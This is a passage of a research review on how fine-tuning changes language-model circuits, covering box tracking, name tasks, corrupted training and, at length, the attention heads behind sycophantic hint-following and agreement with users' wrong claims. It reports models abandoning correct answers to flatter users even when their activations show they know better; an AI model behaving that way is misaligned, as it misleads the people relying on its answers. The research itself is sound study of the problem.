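In the published lists of heads, five of Llama's value fetchers appear among Goat's position transmitters. These heads may have changed roles, or the difference may only reflect where the cutoffs fell, since a head can both affect the output directly and influence later heads. The second explanation seems likelier to me for most of them, because four of the five are still value fetchers in FLoat, which learned from the same data as Goat.

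An experiment in the appendix is more direct evidence for strengthening than the reply. Prakash and colleagues ran Goat's 175-head circuit inside the unmodified Llama-7B, with all other heads mean-ablated, and it got 77% of the prompts right, compared with 66% for the full Llama model. Switching heads off closed about two thirds of the gap to Goat without changing any weights. Llama must already have been able to do much of what Goat does, with other heads interfering. The researchers suspect "negative heads", which make the right answer less likely. FLoat's circuit reached only 69% in Llama, so the size of the effect depends a lot on which heads stay on.

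Another appendix result is harder to reconcile with the circuit staying the same. Removing all of the identified value fetchers leaves Llama with 19% accuracy, close to chance, but leaves Goat with 41% and FLoat with 51%. The fine-tuned models must have other ways of getting the object to the output. These may be backup heads that become active only after an ablation, or heads that the search missed. The experiments don't establish what these heads do.

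Besides leaving the MLP layers untested, the study covers only one task. Wang, Hu and colleagues object in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that work of this kind has used tasks that pretrained models already do well.

Finally, the jump from 66% to 82% was measured on one kind of prompt, with seven boxes and fixed wording. A sharper signal might well help a model handle 12 boxes or messier sentences, especially if fine-tuning moved the representations of different positions further apart, but Prakash and colleagues didn't measure that.

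### Training GPT-2 small on the name task

Goat improved at a task it was never trained on. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) studied the more direct case of training on the task itself. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a raw pretrained model, on 6,360 IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data) and searched for the circuit again at several points during training.

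The average gap between the logits of the right and wrong names rose from about 3.55 before training to 6.32 after one epoch, 11.56 after three and 26.83 after 100. The circuits found each time reproduced at least 98% of this gap. Most of it came from the heads of the original circuit. The newly added heads contributed about 2.2 of the 11.5 logits after three epochs, and only about 0.4 of 26.7 after 100.

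Chhabra and colleagues call this amplification and describe three sources of it.

- Old heads got better at their jobs. One Name Mover, head 9 in layer 9, paid much less attention to the repeated name and wrote the right one more strongly.
- Additional heads started to do the same jobs as the old ones.
- Some Backup Name Movers became regular Name Movers. The direct contribution of one of them to the right answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits after three epochs.

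They also avoided the problem with Goat's value fetchers by using a version of cross-model patching that copied only the attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original one. The original model's own weights still determined what each head copied. Its heads did better with the new patterns, so at least part of the improvement came from attending to the right tokens.

Their MLP checks fill part of the gap in the boxes study. In the name task, only the first MLP layer mattered much, before and after training. Later MLP layers do matter in another task they studied, where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1717 to the year 17" with a later year. After three epochs of training, an important MLP layer still favoured later years over earlier ones, but far more strongly, with logit gaps of up to 140, compared with up to 40 before.

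Still, GPT-2 small almost always favored the right name before fine-tuning, so there were hardly any wrong choices between the two names to correct. Fine-tuning mostly raised its confidence, from odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name to roughly 450 billion to 1 after 100 epochs. A model that already has a working mechanism for a task can lower its training loss by strengthening that mechanism, so there is little pressure to form another. Any other finding by Chhabra and colleagues would have been more surprising.

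Chhabra and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that training GPT-2 small on the task strengthened its Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the right name. They connect this to earlier work on heads that suppress copying, which seem to be involved in how a model compensates for damage. It may also be that a head that lowers the logit of the leading name does so more strongly once the Name Movers increase that name's lead. Either way, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the whole circuit, including the heads that work against the right answer.

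They also examined versions of GPT-2 small fine-tuned on other material, which is closer to Goat's situation. The name gap was 5.39 logits after training on instructions, 4.5 after maths papers and 3.46 after Wikipedia text. So general fine-tuning does not always strengthen the name circuit.

### What corrupted data changed

Chhabra and colleagues then trained GPT-2 small on sentences with wrong answers. In one dataset, the last word was a random name that appeared nowhere else in the sentence ("Mark gave flowers to Stephanie"). After three epochs, the model still ranked the right name first in their example, but only narrowly. "Mary" had a logit of 21.70, and "Elizabeth", which wasn't in the sentence, had 21.40. The Name Movers could no longer copy the right name. The researchers traced this to the S-Inhibition Heads, which normally steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name but were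 now steering them away from both names.

In another dataset, the answer was always the repeated name ("Mark gave flowers to Mark"). After five epochs of fine-tuning, the average gap went from 3.55 logits in favour of the right name to 11.06 in favour of the repeated one. The Name Movers now copied the repeated name, the Negative Name Movers suppressed it, and ablating the S-Inhibition Heads no longer made much difference.

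In a third dataset, the researchers replaced the second mention of the repeated name with a random name ("Tim gave flowers to Rebecca") and found no significant change in the mechanism.

They conclude that corrupted training alters the existing circuit and doesn't introduce new mechanisms. That is a fair description of where the changes happened, although a few new heads did appear, including one that copies the repeated name. But I think it's wrong about the algorithm for the second dataset. The original model detects a repeated name and rules it out. The corrupted model copies the repeated name, and the step that ruled it out no longer has much effect. The corrupted model therefore runs a different algorithm on largely the same heads. So the algorithm probably stayed the same in the clean experiment largely because the training data rewarded the answer it already gave.

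Retraining the corrupted models on correct sentences, for as many epochs as the corruption had taken, restored the original mechanism and made it stronger than before. The circuits found afterwards had faithfulness scores of 95% and 96%. The mechanism for the year task also recovered. Training on earlier years had reversed which years the important MLP layer promoted, and retraining on correct examples restored the original pattern.

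Chhabra and colleagues call this neuroplasticity and take it as a sign of the inertia of pretrained models. A few epochs at a low learning rate may not move the weights far, so the original solution may still be the nearest one. The experiment can't show whether some of the old mechanism survived the corruption or the model rebuilt it from scratch.

### More than seven boxes

Later research complicates the idea that models keep track of boxes by position. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on lists of 3 to 20 items. They found three ways the models retrieve an item, and designed pairs of prompts in which each way leads to a different answer.

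In the original prompt of one example, a bottle is in box C, a pen in box A, a ball in box Q and a rock in box N, and the question is where the rock is. In the second prompt, the bottle is in Q, the ball in A, the pen in C and the rock in N, and the question is where the pen is. The researchers copy the residual stream at the last word from the second run into the original run, just before the model retrieves its answer.

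- If the model answers Q, the copied signal was *positional*. The pen was third in its list, and the third box in the original list is Q.
- If it answers A, the signal was *lexical*. It carried the word "pen", and the pen is in A in the original prompt.
- If it answers C, the signal was *reflexive*. It pointed to the answer token itself, the letter C, wherever that occurs.

A reflexive signal points to the answer but doesn't contain it. When the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer did not occur in the original, the patched model didn't produce that answer. Applying the same patch one layer later did produce it, because by then the model had turned the pointer into a word.

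With 20 items, the positional signal was reliable at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers, and many of the other answers were items close to the right position. As lists got longer, the signal got weaker in the middle and the models relied more on the other two signals.

To see how much each one mattered, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the logits of one small Gemma model. If the three signals point to items p, l and r, the logit of item i is

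Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on the position, and each square bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The positional signal therefore spreads over neighbouring items, while the other two each pick out a single item. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored 0.95. A model with only an exact positional signal scored 0.44, worse than treating all items as equally likely (0.50). Much of the low score comes from assuming the signal is exact, since a positional signal that spreads over neighbouring items scored between 0.69 and 0.84 on its own, depending on where in each clause the answer was.

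These results don't undermine the case for strengthening, but they make it less clear what got stronger. If the positional signal was already blurred in the middle of a seven-box list and fine-tuning sharpened it, Goat should have improved most on the middle boxes, but Prakash and colleagues report only an average over all seven boxes.

Their tests may also have missed the reflexive signal. In their prompts, the object comes before its label, and each word can only attend to earlier words, so "apple" can't contain any information about "F". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that, with this order, models mainly use reflexive pointers to supplement position. But the two prompts in the position test on Llama contain different objects. A pointer to "computer" has no match in the second prompt, so the model can only use position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also saw models fall back on position when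 they removed the words that the other signals pointed to.

Cross-model patching doesn't settle this either, because it uses the same prompt in both models. A better position signal and a better pointer would therefore both lead Llama to the right object. Goat might track positions more accurately than Llama, or it might rely more on pointers. Both would count as strengthening if Llama already used pointers, but they would lead to different failures on long lists. Running the three-way test on both models with 3 to 20 boxes would help distinguish these possibilities.

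*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) offers a ratio that would suit such a comparison. It is the share of answers that follow position divided by the share that follow the other two signals. The paper links this ratio to how a model encodes word order, so the mix varies between transformers.

The mix of signals a model relies on may even change without any training. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines prompts in which someone removes an object from a box. The removal also made Gemma models less likely to name objects from other boxes, in a pattern that suggested a blurred positional signal. This pattern mostly disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples. If two examples can change which signals a model relies on, a different mix in a fine-tuned model is not enough to show that fine-tuning built a new mechanism.

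## Assistant training that changes when and how strongly existing heads act

In the boxes and name tasks, prompts had the same format before and after fine-tuning. Assistant training also changes the format, because chat prompts have special markers around each turn of the conversation. The pretrained model's abilities then have to work in the new format, and its unwanted behaviors may carry over too.

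In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied language models' tendency to abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. For example, a model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly but switch to B if the user adds "I think the answer is B". A common explanation is that assistant training teaches models to agree with people, because human raters can prefer agreement.

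### The heads behind four kinds of hint

The researchers used four kinds of hint: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example that gives the same question a wrong answer. They collected questions on which a model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the hinted option with it. They then patched each head in turn, replacing its output at the last token of the hinted prompt with its output from the prompt without the hint. Finally, they ranked the heads by how many switches each one reversed and patched the top eight together.

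In the instruction-tuned models, the eight heads reversed 92% of held-out switches for Llama-3.1-8B, 85% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% for Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure is slightly inflated because a fifth of its test cases were also used to select the heads. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight heads reversed only 44%.

The four kinds of hint seem to rely on largely the same heads. In the two models tested, heads selected using three kinds of hint still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches on the fourth.

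Each head's role is less clear. Gupta and colleagues call a head a reader if it mostly attends to the letter of the hinted option, and a writer if it mostly attends elsewhere but patching it reverses many switches. The readers might find the letter and the writers might pass it on. The researchers tested this only in Gemma-2-2b. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only 1 when they held the writers fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 switches, and 3 with the writers fixed, so the writers also pass on signals from other heads. A reader may also attend to a letter only because the model is about to choose it.

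Restoring the pretrained weights of these heads had little effect on hint-following, which is evidence that assistant training did not build the behavior into those weights. The researchers copied the query and output weights of three readers and three writers from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B into Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an assistant trained from it. The assistant chose the hinted option on 80% of the test prompts before the copy and on 81–82% afterwards. Copying the key and value weights gave the same result. In Gemma-2-2b, the rate fell from 100% to 95–99%.

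This test shows that the difference between the two models' behaviour doesn't depend on the copied weights. It can't show that the heads work identically in both models, because a copied head still gets its inputs from the assistant's other layers.

Copying just the first two MLP layers from the assistant into the pretrained model raised the share of chat prompts on which that model chose the hinted option from 21% to 57%. Its accuracy without hints rose from 3% to 22%. With the first 12 layers copied in full, the two figures were 90% and 72%, close to or above the assistant's own. Much of what assistant training changed was therefore in early layers, before most of the heads that respond to the hint.

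### Getting the heads to work in chat format

With an accuracy of 3%, the pretrained model could hardly answer multiple-choice questions in chat format, so it had few correct answers that a hint could change. Comparing it with an assistant in this format can therefore make it look resistant to hints. To address this, Gupta and colleagues also tested both models in plain text, which both can process. The table shows how often each model switched to the hinted option on questions that both models answered correctly without the hint.

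| Model | Plain text, pretrained | Plain text, assistant | Chat, pretrained | Chat, assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2b | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In chat format, assistant training seems to make four of the six models more easily swayed. In plain text, only OLMo-2 still shows an increase, and it is not statistically significant in the model's written answers. Four other models switch significantly less often after training, so pretrained models evidently follow hints already.

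To test how much training the model needs before it follows hints in chat format, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no hints. It then chose the hinted option on 86% to 94% of test prompts, depending on which conversations they used. Tulu's SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, did so on 80%. Patching the eight heads from Meta's assistant reversed 54% to 73% of the LoRA model's switches to the hinted option, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%. Fine-tuning on even 200 coding examples had a similar effect on behaviour, although the same heads accounted for less of that effect.

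The training may have switched on a hint-following mechanism, or it may have taught the model a way of answering questions in chat format that includes following hints. An experiment without any training favours the first reading. Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary exchanges before the question, either as chat turns or as the same text without the chat roles. On 41 prompts that the pretrained Llama answered correctly in both formats, the hint changed its answer 46% of the time after the chat turns and never after the plain text. But the 41 prompts came from only 11 questions, the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and the effect was weaker in Gemma (17% against 0%).

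They also reproduced the habit with a single vector, the average difference between the SFT model's and the pretrained model's activations at layer 12 on prompts without hints. When they added this vector to the pretrained model at the last token, the model chose the hinted option 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the SFT model. Adding a random vector instead gave less than 20%. The vector contained no information about any particular hint, so the pretrained model must have supplied the rest of the computation.

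Later heads already respond to hints, and a small change earlier in the model is enough to make them respond to hints in a new format. This is like a model that can already add "27 + 38" and only has to learn to read numbers written as words.

### The RL stage strengthens the effect of hints

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 have public checkpoints from each stage of training, so researchers can compare them to see what each stage changed. Both models go through SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards, in which an answer earns a reward if it passes an automatic check.

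Gupta and colleagues measured susceptibility, which is how much a hint raises the probability of the hinted option, including shifts too small to change the answer. Susceptibility rose from the DPO model to the final RL model in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the rises were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. For user suggestions of varying strength, it rose by 7.5 percentage points in Tulu-3-8B, 7.4 in OLMo-2-7B and 1.5 in OLMo-2-13B. The models' confidence without the hint did not reliably change, so a general loss of confidence doesn't explain the rise.

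The exception was Tulu-3-70B, whose susceptibility didn't change. However, the RL stage barely changed that model. Relative to their size, its weights moved only 1/45 as much as the 8B model's, so the result reveals little about RL on large models. Other parts of assistant training may also matter more than the RL stage. Meta's assistant, built from the same pretrained model as Tulu-3-8B, is 15 to 16 points less susceptible than Tulu's final version. That gap is two to three times as large as the change from Tulu's RL stage on the same sets of questions.

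To find out how the RL stage had this effect, the researchers swapped attention patterns between each RL model and the DPO model it came from, much as Chhabra and colleagues had copied them between versions of GPT-2 small. In six middle layers, they ran each model with the attention patterns that the other produced on the same prompt. If S is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

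M = (S after the swap − S before) / (S of the other model − S before)

For example, if a DPO model has a susceptibility of 0.40 and the RL model 0.46, a swap that raises the DPO model's susceptibility to 0.44 gives M = 0.67. In the experiment, M was 0.72 or 0.73 in Tulu and 0.61 or 0.62 in OLMo, depending on which model received the other's attention. Answers to questions without hints stayed correct.

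The same layers already affect hint-following in pretrained models. Removing the pretrained Llama's attention to the hint in these layers lowered susceptibility from 18 to 5 points, and multiplying that attention by four raised susceptibility to 23. So the RL stage seems to have adjusted a mechanism the model learned in pretraining.

The adjustment extends beyond the reader heads, though. Scaling their attention to match the other model's reproduced none of the behavioural difference in Tulu and a little over a third of it in OLMo. The layer swap also can't show that the extra susceptibility comes from a few existing heads performing the same function more strongly, because the swapped layers contain many heads.

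Gupta and colleagues set pass marks for many of these tests in advance and report missing 13 of them. In the swap test, the six chosen layers were supposed to have more than twice the effect of any control set, but in Tulu, two random sets of layers moved 63% to 74% of the difference. Both sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each pipeline, all avoiding the relevant layers, and none moved as much as 30%. This supports the idea that the change acts on a particular region of the model, but they noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing the first results. In another test, scaling attention to the hint was supposed to move at least 60% of the difference in all four cases, but one case reached only 51%. They recorded their advance decisions in a project log without external timestamps.

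The heads also matter much less outside multiple choice. On open trivia questions where the user states a wrong belief, patching the heads reversed 15.6% of the switches in Gemma-2-2b, compared with at most 7.1% for random heads. In Llama, it reversed four of 56 switches, one more than the best random set. Most of the evidence for a shared mechanism therefore comes from models choosing between lettered options, and the heads may partly overlap with those that select answer letters in general.

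### Following the prompt instead of memory

Developers often want a model to follow a passage in the prompt over what it has memorised. Gupta and Gupta studied this behaviour (Prakhar Gupta worked on both studies). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways and tested each version on 1,089 facts that the starting model had memorised, after a prompt that stated a false version of each. Of the starting model's replies that gave either the false version or the memorised one, 55.8% followed the prompt.

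| Training | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| RL, five variants | +0.4 to +3.6 |
| SFT without conflicting passages | +2.5 |
| SFT on a mixture that includes conflicts | +4.4 |
| SFT mostly on conflicts | +6.2 |
| DPO on pairs that favour the passage's answer | +8.7 |

On new questions like those used for DPO, that model went from 58.6% to 96.4%. The RL gains were small, averaging under two points for each of the two variants repeated with different random seeds. Only one of the five variants directly rewarded following the passage over memory. On about 61% of the training questions, all of the model's sampled answers also earned the same reward, which left RL little to learn from. These results don't show that RL can't strengthen the habit, and Gupta and Gupta don't claim that they do.

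The researchers switched off each head in turn in six of the trained models and listed the eight that mattered most in each. Seven or eight of the heads on each list were also in the starting model's top eight, out of 336 heads in total. The top eight for a matched memory task included none of these heads. This control makes the overlap more convincing than the count alone would be.

The researchers also looked for a relevant signal in the starting model before any training. They took its average activation at layer 21 on prompts where it followed the passage and subtracted its average on prompts where it answered from memory, which gave a direction, d. They then estimated the same direction separately in four trained models. Its cosine with the original was between 0.915 and 0.984, where 1 means the directions are identical. In a DPO run that they followed step by step, the model reached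 93.2% after a fifth of the training, and the cosine never fell below 0.968.

A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the original, so similar directions are not very surprising. A stronger test is to change the activations by adding or subtracting a multiple of d. Subtracting the original model's direction from the DPO model's activations reduced the share of questions on which the model followed the passage to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% for a random vector of the same length. For the model trained with SFT on conflicts, the figures were 26.7% and 67.2%.

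Both trained models evidently need something along the old direction, but the subtraction removed more than the training had added. On a slightly different selection of questions from the same dataset, the untrained model followed the passage 46.7% of the time, above both reduced figures. The subtracted vector was also about half as long as a typical activation, and subtracting it made the DPO model's answers less clear. On 41% of questions, the model's answer didn't settle on either source, compared with 27% for the random vector. So the test is better evidence that the trained models still depend on this signal than that the signal accounts for their gains.

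Adding d to the starting model tests whether a stronger signal is enough. At the highest dose that passed the researchers' checks for side effects, the share rose from 46.7% to 56.9%. DPO had raised it to 75.9% on the same 137 questions, so adding the direction recovered

(56.9 − 46.7) / (75.9 − 46.7) = 35%

of DPO's gain. A higher dose recovered 40% but changed the model's output probabilities by more than the limit that the researchers had adopted. At a still higher dose, the effect began to shrink.

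That leaves about 65% of the gain unexplained. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the method, which adds the same vector to every prompt at one layer and one position. DPO can change many layers and strengthen the signal more on some prompts than on others. It may also involve several signals that the starting model already had. Gupta and Gupta found a second direction, based on whether the prompt contains a passage at all, that also affects the answer, largely independently of the first. They didn't report how much of DPO's gain the two would recover together. The rest could equally come from a computation that the starting model never performed, which they say their tests can't rule out.

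The heads and the direction existed before DPO, so DPO didn't create them. But the starting model was already instruction-tuned, so they may come from earlier post-training by Qwen's developers.

### Comparing an assistant with its pretrained model

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, and also examined a raw pretrained model. They used science questions where a user's wrong opinion changes the model's answer, and separated the heads that carry the opinion from the heads that retrieve an answer.

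To do this, they used three versions of each question: a plain one, one that added "I believe the answer is (B)", and one that swapped the letters of two options so that the right answer moved to B. Both changes make the model answer B, but only the first involves an opinion. They then patched each head's output from the plain version into the other two.

Heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects with and without a stated opinion, so they probably retrieve the answer the model is about to give. Some earlier heads mattered only when there was an opinion. On questions chosen because the opinion had changed the model's answer, patching the four strongest of these earlier heads reduced the rate at which the model adopted the user's answer from 100% to 13.5%. Most of the top ten also mattered on trivia questions without lettered options. This suggests that a mechanism for following stated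 opinions applies more widely beyond multiple choice than the eight heads in *Many Biases, One Circuit* do. The strongest writer in that study is in layer 17, where answer retrieval seems to begin, so it may have a more general role in retrieving answers.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average share of the original answer's lead that they restored by patching each of the assistant's ten strongest heads.

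| Heads | Shared top ten | Pretrained | Assistant | Slope across all heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying the opinion | 7 of 10 | 0.051 | 0.116 | 1.33 |
| Retrieving the answer | 9 of 10 | 0.117 | 0.118 | 1.01 |

A slope of 1 means that heads have about the same effects in both models. Answer retrieval stayed nearly the same, while the heads that carry the opinion became more influential. We would expect this if post-training strengthened one step of a mechanism and left the next unchanged.

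The doubling from 0.051 to 0.116 probably overstates the change. The researchers picked the ten heads with the largest effects in the assistant, and some of these will have ranked high partly by chance. The slope, which includes the weaker heads, suggests an increase of about a third. The effects are also measured as shares of the opinion's total influence, so they could rise even if that total didn't. The researchers compared only one pair of models, and the assistant read chat prompts while the pretrained model read plain text. This difference in format may have contributed to the increase, though it would have to affect the opinion heads without affecting answer retrieval.

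These results also fit the attention swaps. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the opinion starts to influence the last token around layer 12. In Tulu-3-8B, which comes from the same pretrained model, attention in layers 10 to 15 explained most of the change from RL.

### A firmer answer or a weaker hint

A model can become easier to sway because hints affect it more or because it is less confident in its own answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers doesn't separate these causes. It compares 13 pretrained and post-trained models and concludes that post-training changes a model's confidence in its answer far more than it changes the effect of a user's claim. This could explain why some of the assistants in the plain-text comparison switched less often than their pretrained versions, even if their opinion heads had become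 stronger. It is less likely to explain the rise from DPO to RL, because confidence without the hint stayed about the same between those stages.

The stage that matters most also varies between pipelines. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OLMo-3-7B's rate of agreeing with users' wrong claims more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through RL. The paper traces this to the models that wrote the DPO answers. A new model became more sycophantic when the model that wrote the preferred answers was more sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected answers. DPO can therefore increase sycophancy even when its data contains no examples of it.

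DPO can change sycophancy a lot without much changing which heads matter. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared Mistral-7B with Zephyr-7B, a version of it that other researchers had trained with DPO. Sycophancy rose 3.6-fold, while the paper's rank correlation for head importance barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.848.

### Whether RL preserves circuits better than SFT

If post-training mostly reuses old circuits, some methods may damage them less than others. Fine-tuning a model on one subject often makes it worse at others (catastrophic forgetting). Earlier studies found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is because RL preserves more of the model's circuits.

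Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions and searched for a circuit in the starting model, the SFT model and the RL model. Their method resembles the masking used in the boxes study, applied to pairs of chemistry prompts.

The starting model's circuit had 297 heads, the SFT model's about 265 and the RL model's about 296. The RL model kept about 68% of the original heads and the SFT model 52%. For runs that scored high on the new task, the paper also reports 72.5% for RL and 59.0% for SFT after two passes through the data, but it doesn't explain how these figures relate to the first pair. SFT learned the new task faster, and the two methods preserved similar amounts of the circuit when the model had learned only a little.

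Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because each circuit contains about half of the model's 576 heads. A random set as large as the SFT circuit would include 46% of the original heads on average, and one as large as the RL circuit would include 51%. The overlap therefore exceeds chance by roughly 6 to 13 percentage points for SFT and 17 to 21 for RL. A circuit that contains half the model's heads also does little to identify a mechanism. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report how much the circuit changes when they repeat the search on the same model, so some of the apparent loss of heads may be noise.

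It is also unclear what the comparison measures. The methods section describes training the RL model from the SFT model, so RL would have restored old heads that SFT had displaced. But in the graph of the training runs, both methods start with 100% of the original circuit. The search also used chemistry questions, so the circuits are for the subject the model was learning, whereas forgetting concerns other abilities, such as common-sense reasoning and coding. A better test would search for circuits for those abilities and check whether the model gets worse at the abilities whose circuits training damages most.

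The RL model in this study forgot less than the SFT model, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's. This complicates a popular explanation, since researchers often attribute RL's advantage to keeping outputs closer to the original. The study covered only one model and one subject, so it is only weak evidence that preserved heads prevent forgetting, but it is a reason to look inside models when studying forgetting.

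### Reuse can make a model worse

The case for reuse is strongest for hint-following. Pretrained models already follow hints, the same heads matter in assistants, and 200 unrelated examples are enough to bring out the behavior in chat format. The evidence that assistant training adds no new steps is weaker. The early MLP layers that had a large effect when Gupta and colleagues copied them must do something that the pretrained versions don't, at least on chat prompts, but nobody has worked out what. They may just translate the chat format into something that later layers can use, or they may compute something new.

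Strengthening an existing mechanism gave Goat more right answers, but with hints it makes the model give up right answers more easily. The mechanism is still useful when a hint is correct. In Gemma-2-2b, hints that pointed to the right option raised accuracy from 57% to 98%. Cutting attention to hints to a tenth of its original level removed 75% of the errors that wrong hints added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct hints added. Even when a user claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong, the model chose that user's option 71% of the time, compared with 14% without the hint.

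Whether a stronger mechanism counts as an improvement can depend on the test. Gupta and Gupta treat it as progress when a model repeats a false statement from the prompt instead of a fact it learned in training, because they want models to use the documents provided. Gupta, Zhang and Jin treat a similar response to a user's false statement as a failure. Neither study tests whether the two behaviours use the same heads. If they do, training a model to rely on its documents could also make it easier for users to mislead.

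Fine-tuning can also weaken a habit such as sycophancy without removing the mechanism behind it, much as DPO can make a model less toxic without removing its ability to produce toxic text. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, DPO training against sycophancy reduced it from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained to detect sycophancy in the models' activations still detected lying about as well as before, so the internal signals that the two behaviours share seem to have survived.

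## Old capabilities left intact under a small learned change

Sycophancy can fall while the signals behind it survive, but nobody knows exactly how a large model produced the sycophancy, so it is hard to say what survived. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning small transformers whose capabilities they had chosen. Fine-tuning often left the old capability intact and added a small change on top, called a wrapper. The old capability didn't improve, and in some cases the model had only learned to misuse it.

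The researchers used two kinds of base model. They built three-layer models with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into transformer weights, so they knew each model's algorithm before any training. They also pretrained six-layer models, with about three million parameters, on strings from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that expands symbols at random until only letters remain. Markers at the start of each string specified the task and the letter to do it on.

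### A shortcut for counting

The main task is the one in which a model that can count a's has to learn to count b's. The researchers planted a pattern in some or all of the fine-tuning strings:

count(b) = count(a) + q

where q is the same for every string. Suppose q is 1. The string "b a c b a b" has two a's and three b's, so a model that still counts a's and adds 1 gets the right answer. The string "b a c a a c" has three a's and only one b, and there the shortcut gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 1.

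The compiled models learned the shortcut. After fine-tuning on strings that all followed the pattern, one of them counted the b's correctly in 98.3% of new strings with the pattern and in 0.2% of strings without it. It still attended to the a's and almost not at all to the b's. When a tenth of the training strings broke the pattern, accuracy on strings without it rose to 39.3%, and when a fifth did, it rose to 97%.

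### Finding the old count

Jain and colleagues looked for the old capability inside the fine-tuned models in three ways. The most convincing was pruning, which sets selected weights to zero. They used gradients to estimate which weights most interfered with counting a's, then removed those weights. In a compiled model that had learned the shortcut, removing a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by over 60%. Raising accuracy in the grammar-trained models required removing 5 to 15 neurons when the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The models got worse at the new task as they got better at counting a's. The researchers did not train the models after pruning them, so the rest of the network must still have been computing the old count.

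The researchers also trained linear probes on the output of each of the six layers. In most of the fine-tuned models, a probe could read the number of a's about as well as in the pretrained model. This held even when they had deliberately trained a model to give the number of b's whenever a prompt asked for a's. A probe can read information that the model no longer uses, but the probing and pruning results together suggest that the old count was still available and that something later in the model changed it.

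A capability can also seem lost under one prompt and intact under another. In one experiment, three different markers all meant "count", and fine-tuning taught the model to count b's using only one of them. Afterwards, the model could no longer count a's when given that marker, but it still counted them perfectly when given either of the others, provided that counting b's had been common enough in pretraining.

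The third method, reverse fine-tuning, trains the model on its original task again and measures how quickly the ability returns. When b's had been common in pretraining, the models could count a's again after 100 to 1,000 steps. When b's had been rare, they needed about 3,000. For comparison, a model pretrained to count b's needed about 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate to learn to count a's.

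The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, and quick relearning doesn't prove that a mechanism survived intact. The weights may only be a good starting point for rebuilding it, which could also explain how GPT-2 small recovered its name circuit after corrupted training.

### When the capability was rare in pretraining

The grammar experiments varied how often the model had to count b's during pretraining. The table shows how accurately the models counted b's in strings *without* the pattern, before fine-tuning and after 10,000 steps. The last three columns differ in how many of the fine-tuning strings followed the pattern.

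| Share of counting prompts about b's | Learning rate | Before | No strings | 80% of strings | All strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 27% | 52% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁵ | 27% | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁴ | 27% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| 30% | 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| 30% | 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 30% | 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16% |

When b's had been rare, the model reached only 52% at the smallest learning rate, even without a misleading pattern. Small learning rates therefore preserve old capabilities partly because they limit how much the model learns. At 10⁻⁵, the same model went from 27% to nearly 100%, so fine-tuning gave it an ability it had mostly lacked. The model may have reused its existing counting mechanism for a different letter instead of building a second one. The compiled models that learned to count b's at a moderate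 learning rate fit this explanation, since they attended to the b's but also kept attending to the a's.

Learning the new task also reduced accuracy on the old one more when the new task had been rare in earlier training. After the 10⁻⁵ run without the pattern, the model that had rarely seen b's answered only 10% of questions about a's correctly, while the model that already handled both letters well still got 98%. The first model's earlier training may never have required it to distinguish questions about a's from questions about b's.

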